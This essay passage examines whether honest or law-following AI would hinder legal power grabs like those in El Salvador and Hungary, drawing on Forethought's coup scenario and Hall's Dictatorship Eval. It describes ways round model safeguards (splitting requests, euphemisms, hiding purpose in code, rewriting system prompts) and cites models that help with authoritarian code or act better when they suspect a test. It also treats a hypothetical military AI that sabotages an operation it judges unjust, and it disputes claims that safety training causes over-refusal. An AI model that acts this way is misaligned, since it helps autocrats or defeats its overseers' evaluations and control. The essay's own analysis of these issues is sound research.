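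For most of this period, pollsters put Bukele's approval between 80% and 90%. Voters had a reason to like him, because the official murder rate fell from 38 per 100,000 people in 2019 to 1.9 in 2024. The government had declared an emergency after a gang massacre in March 2022 and arrested more than 80,000 people. The approval figures may be somewhat inflated, since about six in ten people in a 2025 survey by the Central American University in San Salvador thought that someone who criticised the government would probably suffer for it. But the figures would have to be far off for Bukele to lack a majority.

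### Hungary

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the list vote and 68% of the seats in 2010, enough to change the constitution alone. It amended the old constitution a dozen times, then replaced it. Fidesz ended the opposition parties' say in nominating Constitutional Court judges, enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and restricted its power to review laws on taxes and the budget. It also removed roughly a tenth of the other judges by lowering the retirement age. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in November 2012 that this was illegal age discrimination, but by then Fidesz had filled many of the senior posts.

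Under the new election law, Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in 2014 with 45% of the vote. It won two-thirds majorities again in 2018 and 2022. In 2018, owners friendly to the party handed more than 400 media outlets to a single pro-government foundation.

Orbán lost the election on April 12, 2026. The Tisza party, led by his former ally Péter Magyar, won just over half of the vote and more than two thirds of the seats. Orbán conceded that night, and Magyar became prime minister in May.

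Hungary's election rules were built to magnify the lead of whichever party came first. They helped Fidesz until Tisza overtook it, and then gave Magyar the two-thirds majority he needed to undo Orbán's constitution. If he had won only 55% of the seats, he would still have faced a president, a chief prosecutor and a Constitutional Court chosen by Fidesz, along with many laws that only a two-thirds majority can change. Fidesz's control through law lasted sixteen years and survived three elections, but ended once the party became truly unpopular. The economy had stagnated, and a 2024 scandal over a pardon in a child-abuse case had forced out a Fidesz president and launched Magyar's political career.

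This is weak evidence that the same would happen in El Salvador. Hungary belongs to the European Union, which had frozen billions of euros in funding for the country. Orbán had no policy of mass arrests, and he let the opposition campaign and accepted the vote count. Bukele has not yet faced an election he might lose.

### Does the method need deception?

In his 2015 article "Stealth Authoritarianism," Ozan Varol argues that this method works by hiding repression behind ordinary law. Much evidence supports this view. Fidesz did not tell voters in 2010 that it would write a new constitution. Its stated aim of equalizing pension ages did not require pushing out experienced judges within months. In 2024 Bukele told *Time* magazine that he would not seek a third term, and a year later his legislators made one possible.

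The dismissal of El Salvador's attorney general may also have had a hidden purpose. Raúl Melara's office had been investigating whether Bukele's officials had made a secret deal with the gangs to reduce killings. His successor disbanded the unit running the investigation. The government has always denied that there was a deal.

But people also went along when the effects were plain. El Salvador's opposition parties, newspapers and bar associations had all said that a second term was unconstitutional, yet voters re-elected Bukele by a huge margin. His running mate, Félix Ulloa, told *The New York Times* shortly before the vote that they were eliminating the old democracy and replacing it with something new. The newspaper El Faro had published evidence of the gang negotiations in September 2020, five months before Nuevas Ideas won its first landslide. The denials mattered if voters disbelieved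 the report, but not if they thought a secret deal was acceptable in exchange for fewer murders.

In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested whether voters punish undemocratic behaviour they know about. They asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom openly held undemocratic positions, such as ignoring court rulings or closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party. Most participants still chose the candidate who shared their party and policies. Graham and Svolik estimate that only about 3.5% of voters would realistically punish such behaviour at the polls, which is enough to defeat a candidate only in a close election. Hypothetical candidates are an imperfect guide to real elections, and some participants may not have seen these positions as undemocratic.

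Deception seems to matter most before a party wins its first large majority. Some people who voted for Fidesz in 2010 to punish a discredited socialist government might have stayed at home if they had known what the next sixteen years would bring. Once a party has a two-thirds majority, its legislators know what they are voting for, and the judges it appoints know why it chose them. The party then mainly needs the public not to revolt or vote it out.

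Even without lies, people can misunderstand a long series of technical laws. A voter can read every one of them and still not notice that the new election formula, the new districts and the new audit rules all hurt the same party. An honest AI could help most here, because a citizen or a wavering legislator could give it the whole package and ask what the laws do together. Scheppele spent years doing this analysis for Hungary. But the analysis would not change the outcome in a legislature where 57 of 60 members already know what the laws do together and approve.

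### What AI adds

A government that wants to change the law in its favour needs people to find legal openings, draft the changes and enforce them. AI makes all of this work cheaper, though people who can do it are scarcer in some places than in others.

AI systems became good at legal work early. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 never got above a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. An AI could search the laws of a hundred countries for respectable precedents and draft forty amendments overnight, which would let a government build a Frankenstate much faster than Fidesz did. But Fidesz already had good lawyers, and Bukele had 64 votes and didn't need subtle arguments. AI legal analysis is more useful to a leader who lacks a majority and has to look for gaps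 in the law, such as an office he can fill with an acting appointee or a deadline that lets a hostile court's jurisdiction lapse. His opponents can use AI to find the gaps first, provided that both sides have access to the best systems.

AI probably changes enforcement more. Most states have too few staff to enforce all their rules, so they ignore most violations. The workshop participants concluded that replacing selective enforcement of the EU's data protection law with automated monitoring could give rarely enforced rules effects that legislators never intended. A government that wants to harass its critics could enforce those rules only against them.

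Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 charities, newspapers and businesses criticize the government, and that 60% of them have broken some minor tax rule. A tax office that can audit 200 of them a year would catch about 120 rule-breakers, while an AI that checked every file would catch all 3,000. Each penalty notice could be accurate and each fine lawful, so an AI that never deceives anyone could write all the notices.

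The audits are unfair because the government leaves its own supporters alone. If 60% of them have broken the same rule, revealing this would show that the audits are political. An honest AI with access to the supporters' files would tell a judge who asked, but the government can prevent this by never giving the AI those files.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

If open legal change doesn't depend on deception, a rule against deception won't stop it, and a rule requiring AI to follow the law seems the natural replacement. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, meaning systems that can do a human expert's computer work, should serve their principals only within the bounds of the law. A law-following AI refuses illegal orders and refuses to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. The paper calls an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman".

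They worry most about AI henchmen in government. Like Forethought, they argue that an aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and bureaucrats, who may refuse, and that AI henchmen would remove this safeguard. They add that AI henchmen, unlike officials, don't risk prison or a lawsuit for breaking the law, so the henchmen would obey it only when breaking it might get their principal into trouble.

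O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny an inmate medicine, which permanently damages the inmate's eyesight. In the United States, the inmate can sue a human warden for damages. If an AI warden did the same, the inmate might have nobody to sue, because the law doesn't count the AI as a person, the state may be immune, and the pharmacist was tricked. They therefore want the law to require agencies to test whether AI agents obey the law before giving them sensitive jobs, much as governments refuse security clearances to people with certain convictions. Courts could also annul directives issued by an AI henchman.

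Some people would have AI follow the law rather than values chosen by its developer because they consider law more legitimate. The developers are a few companies that employ a very narrow slice of humanity, whereas in a republic elected representatives write the laws and independent courts interpret them. Legal rules are also usually clearer than moral ones, and disputes about them have an established way of being settled. But these advantages depend on the legislature and courts, which an autocratic legalist tries to capture.

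### OpenAI's rules

Developers already write some of this into their own rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command. Developers and users cannot override its "root" rules, which come only from the document itself. The *Model Spec* states that the models should never be used to facilitate persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for "targeted or scaled exclusion", manipulation, undermining human autonomy or "eroding participation in civic processes".

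OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new structure based on five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises each one. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

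Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions of OpenAI's Model Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reports that the red lines on persecution, surveillance and civic participation are unchanged. The description of what root rules are for now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and "violating applicable laws", which he thinks is a change for the worse. A new note bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden work. This might have stopped the AI in Forethought's example from building the general a regiment that breaks the law.

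These rules fit some steps in a legal power grab better than others. A request to pick out opposition donors for tax audits looks like persecution or targeted exclusion. A request to draft an amendment that abolishes term limits probably doesn't, since proposing one is lawful in most countries and voters can still vote. Lowering judges' retirement age has even less to do with civic participation. In the 2025 version, the red lines also appear as OpenAI's commitments in an overview written mainly for human readers, so it is uncertain how strongly they govern a model's answer to a borderline request.

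OpenAI also has a reason not to let the model fill these gaps itself. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. The new version, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. A model that refused to help a popular government with a lawful amendment because it considered the amendment bad for democracy would come close to doing that. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also opposes AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few", and a model that helps every lawful majority may sometimes contribute to that concentration.

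### When the law has changed

Hungary is the simplest case in which a law-following AI would have failed as a safeguard. Fidesz had the two-thirds majority that the old constitution required for replacing it, and used that majority to pass a new one. A law-following AI in the Hungarian justice ministry could have drafted nearly all of the legislation. It might usefully have objected to the judges' early retirement, because EU law forbids age discrimination, but it would have had no legal objection to the new constitution or the election law.

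Law can also require cruelty. A machine that followed Vichy law would have tabulated the census column that René Carmille reportedly suppressed.

In El Salvador, people disagreed about what the law was. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI could settle such questions by relying on its own reading of the legal texts or by predicting how a court would rule. They find prediction more appealing, because an AI's own reading might lead it to radical conclusions that destabilise the legal order. The two methods give nearly opposite results when applied to Bukele's main steps.

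| Step | AI that relies on its own reading | AI that predicts the sitting court |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the judges, May 2021 | Probably refuses, because the Assembly gave them no hearing | Refuses while the old judges sit, and helps once the new ones are installed |
| Registering Bukele for a second term, 2023 | Probably refuses, because several articles forbade it | Helps |
| Abolishing term limits, July 2025 | Probably refuses, because the constitution barred changes to its rules on alternation in the presidency | Almost certainly helps |

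An AI that predicts how courts will rule would have been an obstacle for one night. O'Keefe and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by saying that the AI must not count on bribing or intimidating judges when it predicts a ruling. By the same logic, it should ignore judges who hold their seats illegally. But it would then have to decide for itself which judges are lawful, which brings back the danger of relying on its own reading of the law.

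Control of the courts also becomes more valuable if AIs obey their rulings. Human officials respond to a dubious ruling in different ways, and some delay complying, whereas thousands of copies of one AI would change their behaviour on the same day. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could redirect every law-following AI in the country, and suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges hear such disputes first. That would help against one eccentric judge, but not in a country where the government has replaced a third of the judiciary.

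They also leave open whether an American president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch would let him overrule the AI. If it would, an AI that obeys the law could end up obeying whatever the president's lawyers say the law is.

### How defenders reply

O'Keefe and colleagues, who defend the proposal, say that the law need not be the only constraint on AI agents, which may still have to reason morally. They argue that alignment to law deserves more research than alignment to values picked by developers, which would let a company decide when an elected government has gone too far. This is a fair reply to the objection that laws can be evil, but it means that something other than the law would have to prevent a power grab in a country like Hungary.

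Few power grabs are legal from beginning to end. Bukele's later steps in El Salvador all depended on a court that his party had created by dismissing five judges without a hearing. An AI that blocks only the clearly illegal step can therefore also stop the lawful-looking steps that depend on it. In 2021, 64 legislators and some police officers carried out the dismissals, so no AI could have prevented them by refusing to help. A government that had automated its police and ministries would find an AI's refusal much harder to get around.

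The *AI 2027* scenario, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, suggests that in contested cases military AI could either follow its best interpretation of the law or stay out and leave the dispute to human soldiers. Staying out favours whoever already controls the building or, as Davidson warned, whoever commands the few machines that don't stay out.

Defenders can also choose which laws the AI follows. In a discussion under *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, one defender explains that the AI was only ever meant to follow a defined set of human-made rules, not every law. A legislature could include the core of the constitution in that set and protect it against quick changes. For example, an amendment that gives the current leader more power might bind the AI only after the next election.

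El Salvador had a rule much like this. One Assembly had to approve a constitutional amendment and the next had to ratify it, so that voters could intervene. Voters elected a new Assembly in February 2024. At the end of April, two days before it was replaced, the outgoing Assembly approved an amendment that would let a single Assembly change the constitution with three quarters of its members. The new Assembly ratified the amendment in January 2025, and six months later it abolished term limits in one day. An AI checking whether two Assemblies had approved the new procedure would have found that they had.

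## An executive power grab worked through with an honest but obedient AI

Real attempts to seize power mix these methods. Montesinos paid legislators, used a compliant judge to take a television channel from its owner, and funded smears in the tabloids to keep one president in office. An honest AI working for such a man would refuse some tasks and do the rest, so its effect would depend on whether he could succeed without its help on the tasks it refused.

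Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups includes a scenario that combines most of the pathways. A head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new government agency, citing national security. He alone gains access to a huge AI workforce that surpasses any human at political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. His party then wins landslides with targeted messages. He uses the AI systems to watch the population, take selected opponents to court and launch a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. He blames the attack on a foreign power and takes emergency powers. By the end, so few checks on him remain that he can replace the legislature with a body of his own without serious resistance.

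Suppose the AI workforce is honest but otherwise obedient. The table below applies the three standards of honesty to each step. The refusals are cumulative from left to right, so an AI that won't mislead people also refuses everything in the column before.

| Step | Whom he must fool, force or persuade | AI that tells no lies refuses to | AI that also does not mislead refuses to | AI that also won't help deceive refuses to | Honest substitute and its cost |
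|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralise AI development | Persuade legislators to pay; persuade or force companies | Tell legislators that a rival country is further ahead than it is | Show them only the alarming half of the evidence | Write an inflated threat report for him to sign | Cite a real rivalry and rely on party discipline; slower, and legislators may attach conditions |
| Gain sole access | Staff must comply; overseers must not know or not object | Tell an inspector that others have the same access | Answer with a true but outdated list of users | Prepare false access records | Classify the list and decline to answer; staff may resign or talk |
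| Win landslides | Persuade or fool voters | Make false claims to voters | Leave out facts that would change their minds | Write false stories for others to publish | Use true arguments and generous spending; smaller majorities |
| Watch the population | Police and data companies must comply; the public must be afraid | Deny that the programme exists | Describe only its use against criminals | Draft a minister's false denial | Announce it; organisers take more care and courts may object |
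| Take opponents to court | Judges must accept the cases | Tell a judge that politics played no part | Show only statistics that make the choice look neutral | Draft a false account of how prosecutors chose | Bring accurate cases and don't explain the choice; opponents with clean records escape |
| Stage a cyberattack | Fool the public, legislators, officers and allies | Say that a foreign power did it | Recite that power's past attacks to suggest that it did | Forge evidence for investigators | Exploit or provoke a real crisis; he loses control of the timing and may get a war |
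| Take emergency powers | Persuade whoever must approve them; officials must obey | Vouch for his story about the attack | List the damage so that legislators assume a foreign culprit | Draft a speech that repeats the story | Have a loyal majority approve them anyway; a court may object and officials may hesitate |
| Dissolve the legislature | Force the deputies out; soldiers or machines must obey | Tell officers that a court has approved it | Quote only the favourable legal opinions | Write a fake court ruling | Give the order openly; he needs forces that will obey it |

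Every row contains something an honest AI would refuse, but in most rows the president can leave it out. The cyberattack is the exception, because it depends on people blaming somebody else. If everyone knew he had ordered it, the attack would justify removing him.

Even this step is hard to cover with rules about honesty. An AI that only avoids lying could break into a power grid, because doing so requires no statement. It could also leave false traces that point abroad, since these mislead without stating anything, as a borrowed police uniform does. A rule against misleading people forbids the traces only if it protects the investigators who will find them. The widest standard forbids the traces outright, and forbids the attack too if the AI knows that the president will lie about it. If he gives the order without saying why, only some other rule, such as one against breaking the law, would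 stop the AI from carrying out the attack.

The landslides are the scenario's least convincing step, with or without lies. The persuasion experiments suggest that honesty would lose the president few votes, but "perfectly calibrated messaging" would have to be much more persuasive than anything researchers have measured to produce landslides. Without such messaging, the president would depend more on real popularity, as Bukele did.

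He must also keep people from seeing where the early steps lead. An honest AI would find this harder to obstruct than a false claim about a cyberattack, because he can stay silent about his intentions and the AI may not know them. He may not have formed them yet. Forethought points out that leaders have reasons to want loyal AI even if they have no plan to seize power, because it also helps them with their ordinary goals.

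### Fewer people to fool

The scenario also shows how automation could make deception less important. Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, said in a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, that launching a coup, running Amazon or invading a country now takes the cooperation of many people. She said this "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be", and she expects AI to remove that limit.

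The president has to force, bribe or fool people who would refuse to help if they understood the plan. An obedient AI doing their jobs would help without any of this. So each job that passes from a person to an obedient AI leaves the president with one fewer person to fool, and the AI's honesty protects the public less. This can be called the substitution argument.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Say that the president needs a share *r* of the posts in a ministry to carry out his orders. Obedient AI fills a share *s* of the posts, and a share *c* of the remaining human officials would comply even if they knew everything. The share of posts whose holders he must fool, or else force or buy, is then

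d = r − s − (1 − s)c

and he need not fool anyone once this reaches zero. The table uses an invented *c* of 30%.

| Posts that obedient AI fills | Must fool, if 60% of posts have to cooperate | Must fool, if 95% have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 65% |
| 20% | 16% | 51% |
| 40% | 2% | 37% |
| 60% | nobody | 23% |
| 90% | nobody | 2% |

Deception stops being necessary once AI fills about 43% of the posts under the lower requirement, or about 93% under the higher one. Issuing fines fits the lower requirement, because the office can send out most of them even if many officials refuse. Keeping a staged cyberattack secret is closer to the higher one, because almost everyone who knows must stay quiet. Automation would therefore make deception unnecessary for routine repression long before it would for conspiracies.

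The calculation wrongly treats all officials as equally important. If the law requires one particular judge's signature, automating the other 99% of the courthouse doesn't get around that requirement. The calculation also leaves out citizens outside government, who lose influence when the state no longer depends on their taxes. Forethought compares AI revenue to oil revenue, which lets some governments neglect their citizens for this reason. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would also have less to fear from a strike, especially if AI could do the strikers' work.

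The argument depends most on the AI being obedient. If the AI systems refuse to help with coups, the president has to deceive them instead of the officials. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade military AI systems to side with them. Deceiving AI systems might be easier than deceiving a thousand officials, because an argument that convinces one copy of a model will probably convince the others. But it might be harder if the model checks the president's claims against sources he doesn't control.

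### Deception before automation

One objection to the substitution argument is that it describes only the end of the process. Before the president can staff a ministry with AI, people have to let him. Legislators fund it, engineers hand over the models and auditors test them. He can still lose at this stage, so a lie that seems minor here may matter more than a spectacular one later. If a committee asks the new agency's AI who can use its strongest model, and the AI truthfully answers that only the president can, the plan may fail at its second step.

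This seems right about the timing, but a president with enough support can take the early steps openly. In another Forethought scenario, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put his directives first, with only minimal checks on whether those directives are legal. The press protests and officials resign, but the courts, under pressure, let him go ahead. His plan doesn't require deceiving anyone about whom the systems obey.

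An honest AI is also better at reporting the rules it operates under than the president's intentions. It can report who can give it orders, who can read its logs and which requests it must keep from the auditors, but it may have no information about whether the president plans to close the legislature in six years. Legislators would learn more by asking about those rules than by asking whether he is planning a coup.

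They can ask only if they have access, though. After the second step of the scenario, only the president can talk to the best systems, so only he benefits from their honesty, for example by getting truthful advice about which judges will resist. Hadshar thinks that some narrow groups are probably more important checks than the general public, and wonders how journalists and the Supreme Court will get and analyse information in 10 or 20 years. One measure she favours is giving several branches of government the best AI, which would let the president's opponents question an honest model too.

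### What delay is worth

Another objection is that it may be enough for an honest AI to make a power grab slower or harder, even if it doesn't make one impossible. Yoon's martial law failed within six hours partly because soldiers did not keep lawmakers out of the building for long enough. Forethought makes a broader version of this argument for safeguards that a determined leader could remove. It argues that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would try only if they happened to get an easy chance. Modest obstacles could therefore prevent most attempts, even if none of them would stop a determined leader.

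Delay also gives a plan more time to fail. Suppose that each month the plan has a 3% chance of being exposed or losing an essential ally. Its chance of surviving two years is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. If the AI's refusals add a third year, that chance falls to about 33%, and an election during that year could reduce it much further.

But if legislators simply wait, the president may need less deception by the time he tries again. If obedient AI takes over another fifth of the ministry's posts during the extra year, the share he must fool falls from 30% to 16% in the first column of the calculation. A delay therefore helps most when it runs past the end of his term, or when legislators use it to limit what the AI may do.

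An honest AI makes the power grab harder because it refuses to forge evidence or invent witnesses, so the president again needs human accomplices for the work he most needs to hide. This partly reverses the substitution argument, to a degree that depends on how much deception the plan requires. He can tell a single lie on television himself, but sending a million different false messages to voters would take a large staff or a less scrupulous AI.

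### The Dictatorship Eval

The honest but obedient AI is a thought experiment. Developers train real models to be honest and to refuse many harmful requests. Andy Hall's Dictatorship Eval, introduced in the section on surveillance, tests whether models refuse to help with authoritarian projects.

Hall based his 138 scenarios on historical authoritarian playbooks. They include spreading disinformation and rigging an AI model to hide safety problems from inspectors, as well as surveillance and targeting critics. The requests came at six levels of difficulty. The easiest stated what the user wanted. Others used euphemisms, spread the request over several messages or put it in a document. At the hardest level, only the surrounding code revealed the purpose. An answer counted as resistance if it scored at least 4 out of 5, meaning the model refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part.

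Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request and every request spread over several messages. Grok resisted much less when requests were spread out, and DeepSeek complied with all of those requests. GPT-5.4 also resisted every request in a document, while Claude resisted somewhat less. Euphemisms made all five models a little more compliant. The models almost never refused coding requests. Opus 4.6, for example, added logging to software that identified the company's critics among its users and gave them worse answers. In a rare exception, Opus 4.6 refused to improve code for identifying dissidents and disrupting their activities.

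These results suggest that, in Forethought's scenario, the best models of early 2026 would have refused to help a president who told them what he was doing, but would have helped a ministry that sent them one routine software job after another. Most of the surveillance and selective litigation work would probably reach them as jobs of that kind.

Hall reports his results by model and difficulty, so they don't show whether models resist deceptive requests more than coercive ones. The examples he describes only faintly suggest that models resist coercive requests more. The two outright refusals were both of coercive projects. One was the dissident software, and the other was a facial-recognition system for disrupting protests, which GPT-5.4 declined to design. Several deceptive requests succeeded. Grok designed a court reform to end judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary",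 and Gemini agreed to build a system that would give executives honest answers and ordinary users manipulated ones. But DeepSeek also designed a coercive "Civic Responsibility Score" that punished people for joining unauthorised protests. Hall chose these cases to illustrate other points, and they come from different models and difficulty levels. He has published every prompt and response, so somebody could sort the whole set into deceptive and coercive requests.

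Hall rotated the AI models that scored the answers so that none scored its own. He tested the models without a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions an organisation writes for an AI system it uses. A real ministry would write one, and could use it to describe the work as lawful and routine. Hall also says that testing the public version cannot show what someone inside a government or an AI company could get from a version with special access.

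Hall also doubts that models should always refuse. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from an honest administrator or a censor, and a model often can't tell which. If it refuses everything that sounds suspicious, it becomes useless for most government work, and private companies end up overruling elected officials. He concludes that models should at least be able to recognise what they are helping to build, while democratic rules and contracts determine how they respond. This is sensible but limited, because the president in the scenario is taking over those rules, among other things.

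### Newer models

Later versions of the test suggest that models have improved. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* copied the public leaderboard on July 20, 2026, when it covered 20 models, nine levels of difficulty, and 103 scenarios that Hall had withheld from publication.

| Developer | Earlier model | Resisted | Later model | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5% | Claude Fable 5 | 91.3% |
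| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 25.2% | Grok 4.5 | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.7% |

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, resisted 90.3%, so not every Chinese developer's models score as low as DeepSeek's. Some models also seem to have become better at detecting harmful code. According to Live in the Future, Fable 5 resisted 22 of 24 requests in which a coding project turned harmful step by step. The figures for individual levels need caution, because the article reports that Llama 4 Maverick refused every direct request but resisted 0% of the whole set. Both can't be true if the set contained any direct requests.

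The requests in the article's finding that Fable 5 "refuses 91% of requests" were requests to help a dictator, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless ones. It therefore doesn't support the article's conclusion that safety training makes models refuse useful work. Anthropic's results for a related model are evidence against that conclusion. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports tests from before the model's release in May, found that Opus 4.8 cooperated less with misuse than Opus 4.7 and also refused fewer harmless requests.

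That system card includes a measure called "Undermining liberal democracy", which Anthropic says Hall's test inspired. It covers planning a coup or an autogolpe, tampering with elections, and surveillance, censorship or intimidation for political ends. One AI model probes the model under test in about 1,300 invented scenarios, a second model repeats them, and a judge model scores the conversations. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reports that Opus 4.8 improved on its predecessors and that the more capable Mythos seemed to do better still. On the July leaderboard for Hall's test, though, Opus 4.8 resisted 86.4% of requests and Opus 4.7 resisted 88.3%. The gap is two scenarios out of 103, so the two models are probably about equal on that test.

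Anthropic separately scores compliance with instructions to deceive a user, so its results come closer than Hall's to comparing deception with coercion. But its measure for undermining democracy still combines deception and coercion, because it covers intimidation as well as election tampering, which is often deceptive. Anthropic also observed that Opus 4.8's willingness to help with some sensitive requests depended on which country it inferred it was in, which would be a flaw in a safeguard against power grabs.

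These scores may overstate how well the model behaves. Opus 4.8 readily judged Anthropic's fully simulated conversations to be less realistic than records of real use, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, adds that the evaluators came largely from the same family of models. Their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

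Newer models are not always more resistant, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. It also more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify, a worrying weakness in a system a president might use. And it more often followed system prompts telling it to lie when it judged the lie would do little harm. A president could exploit this by dividing a large deception into small claims that each look harmless.

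### Can an AI's character stop a determined president?

Even a model that resisted every request in these tests would be of limited use if the president could simply replace it. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that an AI's character still matters, meaning its stable dispositions in ethically significant situations, such as how obedient, honest or cooperative it is. They recall the Alpha Group's refusal in 1991, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged an alert of an American missile launch to be a false alarm and did not pass it on. If AI systems hold such posts in future, their dispositions will decide similar cases. The companies that train these systems are in effect choosing the workforce for much of the world.

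MacAskill and Davidson also give arguments against their own position. Competition may push companies towards models that do whatever customers want, particularly for military use. Users' instructions then limit the model's character further. Someone who wants power badly enough will ignore an AI's objections or tell it to act differently. They can also trick the model into breaking its rules, divide the job into innocent-looking tasks, rewrite the system prompt or retrain the model.

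They reply in part that these pressures leave room for choice. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok behave differently, and all have customers. Constitutional crises are so rare that a company hardly gains or loses business over how its model would act in one, so a developer could make its model behave well there at almost no commercial cost. This is a good answer about competition, but it doesn't help much once a president has taken over the developers, as he does in the first step of the scenario.

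They also point out that people often don't know exactly what they want, which leaves an AI room to influence them. Their example is a voter who asks whom to vote for and would be happy with many kinds of answer. A president who wants to get rid of the legislature has a much clearer goal. The point applies better to him years earlier, when he is still wondering how to deal with a hostile court and an adviser's reaction might change what he attempts.

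Their argument from habit seems stronger here. People who are used to AI systems with ethical commitments may be horrified when one helps with something wrong, and may criticise companies that let customers train those commitments away, whereas people who are used to AI as a pure instrument will expect it to do anything legal. In the first kind of society, if a president ordered engineers to remove the model's objections to coups, people would recognise the order as a warning. He would also need engineers who agreed to do it and kept quiet, at least until AI could do that job too.

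An AI's good character can also lead customers to replace it. In one of MacAskill and Davidson's examples, a military AI reasonably concludes that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses its maker of building an ideological weapon and switches to a competitor's purely obedient model. Customers can switch for good reasons too. Live in the Future describes how the AI company Hugging Face, investigating a break-in in July 2026, found that leading commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' code, so it ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own computers instead.

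To avoid this, MacAskill and Davidson propose "compromise alignment", in which people in power agree in advance on how AI systems should behave. The version of the essay in Forethought's newsletter illustrates this with a constitutional crisis in which the branches of government disagree about whether an order is legal. If one company wrote the AI's rules and never tested them on such a case, nobody knows what the systems will do, and rival factions compete to exploit the uncertainty. Everyone can predict how the systems will react if both parties helped write the rules and tested them on thousands of crises, so a president could see beforehand that the systems wouldn't help him. But the compromise needs his agreement too, and he may insist on an exception for his own orders.

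Hall is more pessimistic. He writes in Free Systems that the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's safeguards, and that constitutions for AI must restrain such people from outside the model. He is probably right about someone with full control of training and plenty of time. But a president gains that control only after the first steps of the scenario, and until then he depends on a model whose character others chose.

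The disagreement is partly about what kind of president to imagine. Suppose a model that refuses to help with power grabs deters 60% of opportunistic would-be autocrats but only 5% of determined ones. If four in five are opportunists, the model prevents 49% of attempts (0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.05). If only one in five is an opportunist, it prevents 16%. Nobody knows the real proportions, and a president can move from one group to the other as his term runs out.
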